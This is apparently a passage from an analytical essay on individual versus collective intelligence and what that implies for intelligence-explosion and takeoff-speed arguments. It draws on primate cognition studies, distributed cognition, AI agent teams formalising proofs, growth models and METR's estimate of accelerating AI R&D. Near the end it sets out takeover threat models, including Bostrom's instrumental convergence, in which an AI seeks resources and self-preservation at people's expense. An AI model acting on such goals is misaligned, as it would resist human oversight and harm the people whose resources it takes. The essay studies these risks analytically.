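The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in his 2018 post "Takeoff speeds". He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so their weakness in these areas tells us little. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarises the argument, human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been improving cultural ability all along, and AI developers, unlike evolution, will constantly work on whatever makes their systems more useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky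 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in the debate.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that most animals' learning is lost when they die. Each generation goes through billions of steps of learning but passes on only a slight change in its genes. Humans escaped this waste when they began to pass on large amounts of knowledge. Developers can already keep and copy what an AI has learned, so Pope expects no similar jump in AI.

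### Brains that can learn a culture

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken requests but never spoke. Speech was an unfair test because chimpanzees have little control over their voices, but apes that later learned hand signs also fell far short of human language. Living among people isn't enough to acquire their culture. The capacity for culture is a feature of individual brains, so even if much of human ability comes from culture, brains are still part of the explanation.

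A toy calculation shows how a small difference between brains could matter so much. Suppose each generation retains a share s of what its parents knew and makes d new discoveries. The stock of knowledge, K, stops growing when K = sK + d, which gives K = d/(1 − s). If d is 1, the stock settles at 10 when people retain 90% and at 100 when they retain 99%. Retaining a tenth more therefore produces ten times as much knowledge, whereas making a tenth more discoveries at 90% retention would raise the stock only from 10 to 11.

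Both sides can use this result. A minor change in individual brains has an enormous effect, as in the chimpanzee argument, but it works through culture and takes a long time. The first generation with better copying knows 10.9 things instead of 10, and its descendants need 69 generations to get halfway from 10 to 100. A machine might not need that long, because language models learn from text in which people have already recorded much of their culture.

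Steven Pinker, who accused AI-risk writers of projecting male ambition onto machines, combines the two explanations in "The cognitive niche" (2010). He argues that humans live by reasoning about cause and effect. A hunter can invent a trap in an afternoon, while the prey would need many generations to evolve a defence. He thinks this know-how evolved together with language and cooperation because each made the others more valuable. Knowing how to make a good trap is more useful to people who can describe it, and describing it makes more sense among people who return favours. Henrich thinks people often copy useful customs without understanding them, so he and Pinker disagree mainly about how much of culture depends on individual insight.

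Some evidence from orangutans suggests that social and individual learning improve together. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) gave problems to zoo-housed Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, and Bornean orangutans, which are more solitary. The Sumatran orangutans solved the problems better and were more cautious. This fits the theory that natural selection for learning from others also improves the ability to learn alone, but the two species may differ for other reasons.

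### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Esther Herrmann, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published the best-known direct comparison in *Science* in 2007. They gave sixteen tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The physical tasks included following a reward as cups changed places, choosing the larger of two amounts, and picking a tool that would work. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying to do.

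| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Correct on physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Correct on social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

One of the competing theories in *The lemur baseline* is that larger brains help animals learn faster and remember more in general. It predicts that the children should do better than the apes on both kinds of task. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues concluded that their results did not support this theory. Henrich emphasises the copying task, on which most of the children got full marks and most of the apes scored zero.

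The test may have favoured the children because members of their own species demonstrated the solutions and gave the hints. The ages also complicate the comparison. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, and a human ten-year-old would easily beat them on the physical tasks too. Defenders of the social account can attribute that to years of teaching and critics to a more developed brain, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

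A further problem appeared when researchers gave the tests to other animals. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than those of apes, and were surprised to find that they performed largely as well as apes. Ravens also did about as well as apes. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that ten further primate species and four kinds of parrot have taken all or part of the battery. If a baboon scores about as well as a chimpanzee, the physical tasks may be too crude to detect real differences in ability, and the tie between children and chimpanzees is less impressive.

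Chimpanzees also have some awareness of other minds. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object to be, although the chimpanzees knew it was gone. The large gap on social tasks therefore supports the narrower conclusion that young children are far better than apes at learning from people, which is still what a species would need to accumulate culture.

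### How a crew fixes its position

Groups can also solve a problem together in minutes. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described an example in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), based on his time with the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier. Near land, the team had to work out the ship's position every few minutes.

A sailor on each side of the ship looks through a sighting device at landmarks, such as a lighthouse, and reads their compass directions. The sailors report these bearings by telephone to a recorder, who logs them and reads them to the plotter. For each bearing, the plotter draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship must be somewhere on that line, so the lines from three landmarks should cross close to its position. The plotter then estimates where the ship will be next and chooses landmarks for the following round.

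The team often worked at three-minute intervals because this made it easy to estimate the ship's next position. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship travels about 100 yards in that time for each knot of speed. If the ship is moving at 10 knots, the plotter marks off 1,000 yards.

Hutchins used the term "distributed cognition" for work like finding a ship's position, which no one person computes from start to finish. The sailors taking bearings don't have the chart, and the plotter can't see the lighthouse. The chart contains the work of surveyors nobody aboard has met.

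In open water a single sailor does all these jobs, so the calculation is not beyond one person. The crew divides the work near land because it has to be fast and because colleagues can catch mistakes. But Hutchins also saw the team find a new way of working when the ship's main compass failed as it was entering harbour. The team then had to work out each bearing by adding four numbers: the magnetic compass heading, two corrections and the landmark's direction relative to the ship. The plotter and the recorder fumbled at first, but over several dozen bearings they settled into an efficient way of sharing the sums that neither had designed. Simon's relatives and students, by contrast, had only followed the cards he gave them.

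In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a person's mind can include tools. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook he always carries, and Inga, who remembers the address. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role for him that memory plays for Inga. The extended mind still belongs to one person, whereas Hutchins treats the whole crew as the thing that thinks, and the crew's calculation doesn't belong to any one sailor. A defender of the solitary part of the problem-solver model could therefore accept Clark and Chalmers's claim much more easily than Hutchins's.

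### Are some groups generally smarter?

In a 2010 article in *Science*, Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups have something like g. In two studies, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on varied tasks, such as solving visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the first factor explained 43% of the variation in the first study and 44% in the second. They called this factor collective intelligence.

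The members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with this factor (0.15). Groups did better if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). If these results are right, a group's ability depends more on how its members work together than on how clever they are.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and found little support for a general factor. One of their concerns was that some groups might not have been trying. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that performance on five tasks is unrelated, except that one group in ten is bored and scores two standard deviations lower on every task. Boredom alone then produces a correlation of about 0.265 between every pair of tasks. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.265, or 2.06, so the first factor explains 2.06/5,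 or 41%, of the variation. That is almost as much as Woolley and colleagues found, although the groups in the example have no collective intelligence. The example doesn't prove that boredom explains the real data.

In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues published a much larger analysis covering 22 studies, 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. They found a robust collective intelligence factor that also predicted performance on other tasks, and again found that how members worked together mattered more than individual skill. The team included Woolley and another 2010 co-author, so this was not an independent check. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta had reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2017, in three studies of 312 people, where individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

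A general factor would matter less to the social account than this argument might suggest. Hutchins's crew could find the ship's position whether or not it would also have planned a shopping trip well. And all these studies used strangers who met for a few hours, so the groups lacked shared training and written records, two of the main things a navy or a scientific field gives its members.

### Language models as cultural technologies

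*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) applies the social account directly to AI. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, wrote it with the sociologist James Evans and with Cosma Shalizi, who had classed Simon's evening with the index cards as collective cognition. They argue that large models are more like writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies than like minds. A market price condenses a vast amount of information about who wants what, so a buyer can act on it without understanding the economy. A language model similarly condenses a vast amount of human writing, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

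This is a good account of where the models got much of their ability, and it usefully corrects the picture of a machine that works everything out for itself. But Farrell and colleagues also claimed that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and that making them larger would not change this. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Farrell and Shalizi, still calls it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That position has become harder to defend now that developers run the models as agents that plan and carry out long projects, and AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, has produced new mathematics. Learning from a culture does not prevent a system from acting on its own, since every educated person does both.

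Farrell and colleagues make part of this reply themselves. They accept that culture depends on individuals who can explore the world, revise their beliefs and invent things, since "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". They denied only that large models had these abilities, so their article gives little reason to feel reassured about machines that do have them.

### Several voices in one model

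Some researchers think that a single model already reasons like a group. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected such chains for 8,262 problems and had another AI count signs of conversation in them, such as questions followed by answers or one viewpoint contradicting another. Questions followed by answers appeared about 35 percentage points more often in the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than in that of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training, even after the researchers adjusted for text length. In the chain for one chemistry problem, the judging AI identified five perspectives, including a sceptical checker.

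To test whether the conversation helped, Kim and colleagues looked inside a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal feature that becomes active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 such problems, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When the researchers pushed the feature the other way, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

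The researchers also trained small models on the same game and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Conversational habits became more common even though they were not directly rewarded. Models first trained on examples written as dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues. In one family of models, the dialogue group reached 40% accuracy after 150 training steps, while the monologue group reached about 18%.

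The experiments are good evidence that questioning and contradicting an earlier step improves reasoning, but weaker evidence that a society is doing the reasoning. A mathematician working alone also mutters "wait, that's wrong", and the strengthened feature made the model check its results much more often, which could explain much of the gain. Kim and colleagues tested the judging AI on transcripts of real debates, and it estimated the number of speakers well. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether the judge would find several people in one person's private notes. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the chains are a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

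Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) are less cautious in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They write that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one", and that robust reasoning is social even inside a single mind. Their historical example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run. Evans also worked on the other two articles, so the three are not independent support for the social account. That account also risks being impossible to refute, because if a person thinking alone counts as a society, no observation of a lone thinker could count against it.

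### Agent teams and their owners

Teams of separate agents are a better test. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running one of the company's models translated a known proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of linked mathematical statements. Any agent could break a statement into smaller ones, and the others could see which pieces were ready to prove. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean.

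The change of platform is the strongest evidence here for the social account, because better organisation turned a failing team into a successful one. The platform resembles the chart and log on Hutchins's ship, which kept track of the work so that no sailor had to. But a follow-up experiment suggests that the platform deserves less credit. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running a newer model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and left notes in an ordinary shared database. They also started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project. Better individual agents apparently needed less human help to organise themselves, though they still needed a shared record.

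In October 2026, the AI company Axiom Math took on a larger proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians originally proved it in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days and found 34 noteworthy places where they had to depart from the published record. The project page, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, names 31 human contributors and counts 715 papers and books. The agents therefore relied on a century of human culture as well as their own teamwork.

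Both projects suited teams unusually well because mathematicians had already found the proofs, the work could be split into small pieces, and Lean could settle any dispute about whether a piece was correct. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Agents are much less reliable without such structure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that they work efficiently when they can treat one another as tools but struggle as independent peers.

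Groups of language models may also lack the variety that makes human groups useful. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared real discussions with simulated ones that began from the same answers. In the human groups, discussion raised the share of people with the right answer from 11% to 33%. In the simulations, the share rose to 58% with one model and 85% with another, but the simulated groups agreed more than the human ones did.

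The formalisation projects support the claim that organisation and inherited knowledge add greatly to what one mind can do, but not the more comforting idea that a collective intelligence must have many owners. The hundred mathematicians behind the classification worked for different universities over several decades, and any of them could have refused to continue or published an objection. All 1,000 agents in Martin's experiment ran the same company's model, and the company decided what they would work on.

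Farrell and colleagues warned about this kind of concentration, noting that the owners of large models may keep the benefits at other people's expense. Evans and colleagues want AI systems with different values to check one another, as branches of government do, but running many agents does not by itself produce such checks. Outsiders can assemble teams of agents too. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers used three ordinary personal subscriptions to formalise another major theorem, about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, in three days. A university department could afford that, but it would still be renting every agent from the same company.

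## Does the intelligence explosion require a single self-improving mind?

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion compared one machine with one man. Developers now run AI agents in teams of up to a thousand, so a population of machines might do what Good expected of a single one. The argument has four premises, and only some of them involve the problem-solver model.

For an intelligence explosion to happen, AI research has to consist mostly of thinking, so that better thinkers produce better AI. Developers have to be able to get more of this thinking by making machines larger, faster or more numerous. Improvements have to keep leading to further improvements, without ideas becoming too hard to find. The work must also be free of other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips.

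None of the premises requires symbolic AI. Developers can scale thinking by adding copies as well as by enlarging one mind, and ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking. The premise that AI research is mostly thinking comes closest to the picture of a solitary thinker, because it treats colleagues, equipment and inherited knowledge as background. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using things like technology. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history while techne has grown enormously, so a machine with a better mind would not automatically have more techne than a civilisation.

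### When improvement feeds on itself

A simple equation shows what the premise about returns requires. Let I be a system's ability at AI research, whether the system is one machine or a thousand laboratories, and suppose it improves at this rate:

dI/dt = c × Iᵖ

Here dI/dt is the speed of improvement, c is a constant, and p determines how strongly present ability affects that speed. If I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year, every system starts out improving at 10% a year, but later growth differs greatly depending on p.

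| p | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is below 1, ability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer. When p is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When p is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. With p = 2 and a first doubling of 5 years, they take 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10 years in total. No real ability becomes infinite, so in practice growth would speed up until something outside the equation stopped it.

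The value of p depends on two opposing effects. Suppose that doubling a system's ability multiplies its useful research by 2ᵃ, but makes the next 1% improvement take 2ᵇ times as much research. Then p = 1 + a − b. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, p is 1.5 and growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If b is 1.5, p is only 0.5. An intelligence explosion can therefore happen despite diminishing returns, as long as research ability rises faster than research difficulty.

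### One machine in a basement

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else in weeks or hours rather than years or decades. When scientists make a discovery, they know more, but their brains still work the same way. An AI could rewrite the program it thinks with, so an improvement would also speed up the search for the next one.

Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor's first run, each neutron led on average to about 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. At that rate the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,155 generations, which took about two minutes. If the average had been just below 1, the reaction would have died out. The comparison explains how a small change could turn slow progress into rapid growth. But a chain reaction takes place in a pile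 of uranium rather than in one atom, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a single mind.

Hanson agreed that growth could become extremely fast. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years after industrialisation. He thought another such change might cut the doubling time to weeks. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, because growth usually comes from many small innovations that people copy, sell and combine. A lone project would have to outdo everyone else's innovations combined. He also thought that a capable mind depends more on having a lot of specific knowledge than on a few brilliant design principles.

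Yudkowsky replied that AI projects with different designs would find it hard to exchange what their systems had learned, so a leading project might lose little by working alone. Language models count against this reply, since developers can train one model on text written by another even if their internal designs differ.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restated the question in terms of the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. One example was a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a large number of brains is a poor substitute for one better brain. But the game is evidence only about combining brains by vote, which loses most of what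 the best players know. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could build directly on one another's work.

Steven Byrnes defended the single-mind version again in 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. He expects someone to discover a fairly simple learning method like the one in the human cortex, which lets people learn anything from law to rocketry. Because the method is so general, he thinks a system using it would go from seemingly useless to superintelligent with perhaps thirty person-years or less of further work, even if it never improved its own design.

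The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it is good evidence that an efficient design is possible. It is weaker evidence about what one such system could achieve. Byrnes points out that humans invented science and industry without training data from outside humanity, but this took billions of people thousands of years. A machine might do the same by running many fast copies of itself, but those copies would form a society rather than a single mind, and they would need enough computers to run on.

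### Ten thousand artificial scientists

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) had already modelled an intelligence explosion in a group. He measured progress against the whole community of computer scientists, estimating that several thousand of them mattered. He did not expect much to change when one machine matched one scientist. He expected the turning point perhaps ten years later, when about 10,000 copies of that machine would have a combined ability close to the community's.

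At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers would make it halve twice as fast. He also assumed steady spending on artificial researchers, and arrived at this equation:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

- c is the size of the community, human and artificial, starting at 1.
- R is the yearly spending on machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much ability as the entire human community has.
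- A is 0.1733, which makes costs halve every four years while c stays at 1.

In the equation, spending adds artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same spending then buys more researchers. Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the model behaves like the case where p is 2. The community becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and between 21 and 22 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundred times less delays the result by only about 17 years.

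Solomonoff knew that the infinity meant his equations would break down, and predicted only that the community's ability would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. His weakest assumption is that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that the research effort needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips had grown 18-fold since the early 1970s. Under Solomonoff's assumption, the doublings should have become 18 times faster, but they came at about the same pace.

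The philosopher Thorstad lists Solomonoff with Good, Bostrom and Russell among the defenders of the singularity hypothesis, so the collective version has long been part of the same tradition. But in an afterword Solomonoff reconsidered the group, arguing that two experts sharing one head would achieve more than two sharing a room, because scientists can exchange only what they put into words, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. If he was right, a group of machines would have good reason to become more like one mind.

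Evans and colleagues come to nearly the opposite conclusion, calling the picture of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They describe earlier "intelligence explosions", such as the beginnings of language, writing and bureaucracy, as the formation of new social units rather than improvements to individual brains. They expect the next one to involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents. The agents would split into copies, divide up a problem and recombine their results.

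Evans and colleagues' examples make a collective explosion plausible but give little indication of its speed. Writing took thousands of years to spread, whereas software can be copied in minutes. The paper gives no growth rate, and its argument doesn't rule out an explosion as fast as Solomonoff's.

### Science and the self-compiling compiler

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of unfamiliar puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion won't happen. According to the summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he thinks that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in brains, and that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". His main evidence is science, which already improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he judged that science advances at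 a linear pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to grow linearly too as AI advances.

Linear progress corresponds to p = 0 in the growth equation, but whether progress looks linear depends on how it is measured. Chollet was judging the significance of discoveries, and by that standard physics may well have advanced no faster in the 20th century than before. But the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown exponentially for decades. A forecast about AI has to specify which kind of progress matters. An attacker looking for flaws in software, for example, may gain more from additional computing than from significant discoveries.

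Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence is a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the world. Yudkowsky replied that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's perspective. He also pointed out that programs had recently become much better at the board game Go without redesigning themselves, so self-improvement is only one way for ability to rise quickly. The Go programs show this, but only in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

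Ted Chiang offered a more technical objection in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. If a slow compiler that produces very fast programs translates its own source code, the result is a fast compiler that also produces fast programs. Repeating the process produces the same compiler again. The program has improved itself once, and further progress requires a programmer with a new idea.

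The compiler in Chiang's example stops improving because it can apply only the tricks its programmers wrote into it. Early AI programs had a similar limitation. Solomonoff mentions that Newell and Simon failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for itself. Chiang's example therefore counts against any system that can't come up with new ideas about AI. He also argued that civilisation as a whole is the best example of something that makes itself smarter, which is an objection to an intelligence explosion in a single mind but gives some support to a collective one.

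### If experiments set the pace

AI researchers can't tell whether most of their ideas work until they test them on many chips. Suppose that progress depends equally on thinking and experiments, that both start at 1, and that AI then supplies 100 times as much thinking while the number of experiments stays the same.

Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function when one input can partly replace another. If thinking and experiments have equal shares, output is the square root of their product, so 100 times as much thinking with the same number of experiments raises output to √(100 × 1) = 10 times its original level. Researchers could achieve this, for example, by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from each one.

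If the two inputs are harder to substitute for each other, output might instead be their harmonic mean, 2/(1/100 + 1/1), or about 1.98. No amount of thinking could raise it above 2. The first 100-fold increase in thinking therefore raises output either tenfold or less than twofold, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments. The calculation is the same whether one mind does the thinking or a million do.

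Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for the Cobb-Douglas function, 1/2 for the harmonic mean and 0 if the inputs can't replace each other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from a decade of data on four AI companies. One method gave 2.58, which would mean that 100 times more thinking gives about 35 times more output in the example. When they measured computing power by how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean no gain. Data from four companies aren't enough to determine which estimate is right.

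Evidence from 2026 is just as hard to interpret. In July the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published an analysis of Anthropic's report that its researchers were producing eight times as much code. If other research tasks were a severe bottleneck, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster, with researchers spending most of the time saved on those other tasks. A much smaller speed-up in coding could explain the same figure if the bottleneck was not severe. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. This gap could arise if much of the extra speed went into less valuable work, though people are poor judges of both their speed and the value of their work.

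### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

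Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

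The public can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so METR doesn't seem to have found only what it was looking for.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The acceleration therefore came from a company in which thousands of people work with many copies of its models. If METR's estimate is right, AI is already helping to improve AI faster without a single self-improving mind.

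The speedup of the researchers themselves is harder to estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If thinking and experiments matter equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas example, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, raises the figure to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. She compares the effect to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. This is close to Solomonoff's remark about two experts in one head.

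Cotra's estimate would be lower if Anthropic had also run many more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy them more computing power, and uses a model in which software progress is labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Labour would have to rise about 5.3-fold to make software improve 2.5 times as fast if computing stayed constant, but only threefold if computing for experiments doubled. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training as the cause, but this is separate from the computing used for experiments.

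We also can't determine p from one doubling of the pace. The doubling might be the start of an ever-faster process, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Or it might resemble Chiang's compiler, with a large gain from automating the tasks current models can do and much smaller gains afterwards. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks too.

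### Answers that a computer can check

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and AI's most spectacular results of 2026 were on such tasks. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) mentions that in August an OpenAI system produced new mathematics with proofs that other people could check. By November, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI after more than 160 years of trying. These results make it very hard to argue that machines can only rearrange what people already know, since finding such a proof may take new concepts even if checking it does not.

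AI does much worse on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who judged none of them useful.

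AI models also seem less capable in real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-hour benchmark result would therefore correspond to about one hour of everyday research at OpenAI.

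The main reason is probably how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the method needs answers that can be scored. Only some AI research can be. A computer can measure whether a new method trains a model more cheaply, but not whether a research direction will matter in two years or whether a new safety test measures anything worthwhile.

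So the intelligence explosion may depend less on the problem-solver model's assumption of a solitary mind than on its assumption of well-defined problems. If most of the work of improving AI can be turned into problems with checkable answers, the results in mathematics suggest that progress could become very fast. If human judgement has to guide the work at every stage, additional machine thinking will mostly have to wait for people to judge it. The rejected papers support the second possibility for now, but they are evidence only about the agents of 2026, and few people expected AI to solve famous problems in mathematics as soon as it did.

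### From a large company to a small project

A fast rise in AI ability doesn't require a single mind, because the growth equations also apply to a company, an industry or a population of agents. A sudden rise in one small project requires much more. The project has to find an idea that others have missed and build a superior system from it, with few experiments, before anyone copies the idea. It also has to replace the tools, knowledge and division of labour that larger rivals get from others. These conditions are much closer to the old picture of one brilliant mind solving the problem alone.

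Companies trying to build self-improving AI act as if they need more resources than a basement project would have. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars and that another, Discovery Loop, relies on computing power from Google. Byrnes could answer that they are all using the wrong method and will need far less once somebody finds the right one. Their budgets can't refute that prediction, because it is about a method nobody has discovered yet.

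The difference affects whether people could see an intelligence explosion coming. Anthropic's acceleration was visible in benchmark scores, staff surveys and chip purchases, which METR could send people to examine. A basement project like the one Byrnes describes might look like a failed experiment until shortly before it succeeded.

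## Do takeover and dangerous goals depend on how intelligence is defined?

A rapid rise in AI ability would threaten people only if the resulting systems had harmful aims and enough power to carry them out. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes two claims about these aims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. If both are true, a highly intelligent machine might care only about calculating digits of pi and still take resources people need.

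### Skill at planning and judgement about goals

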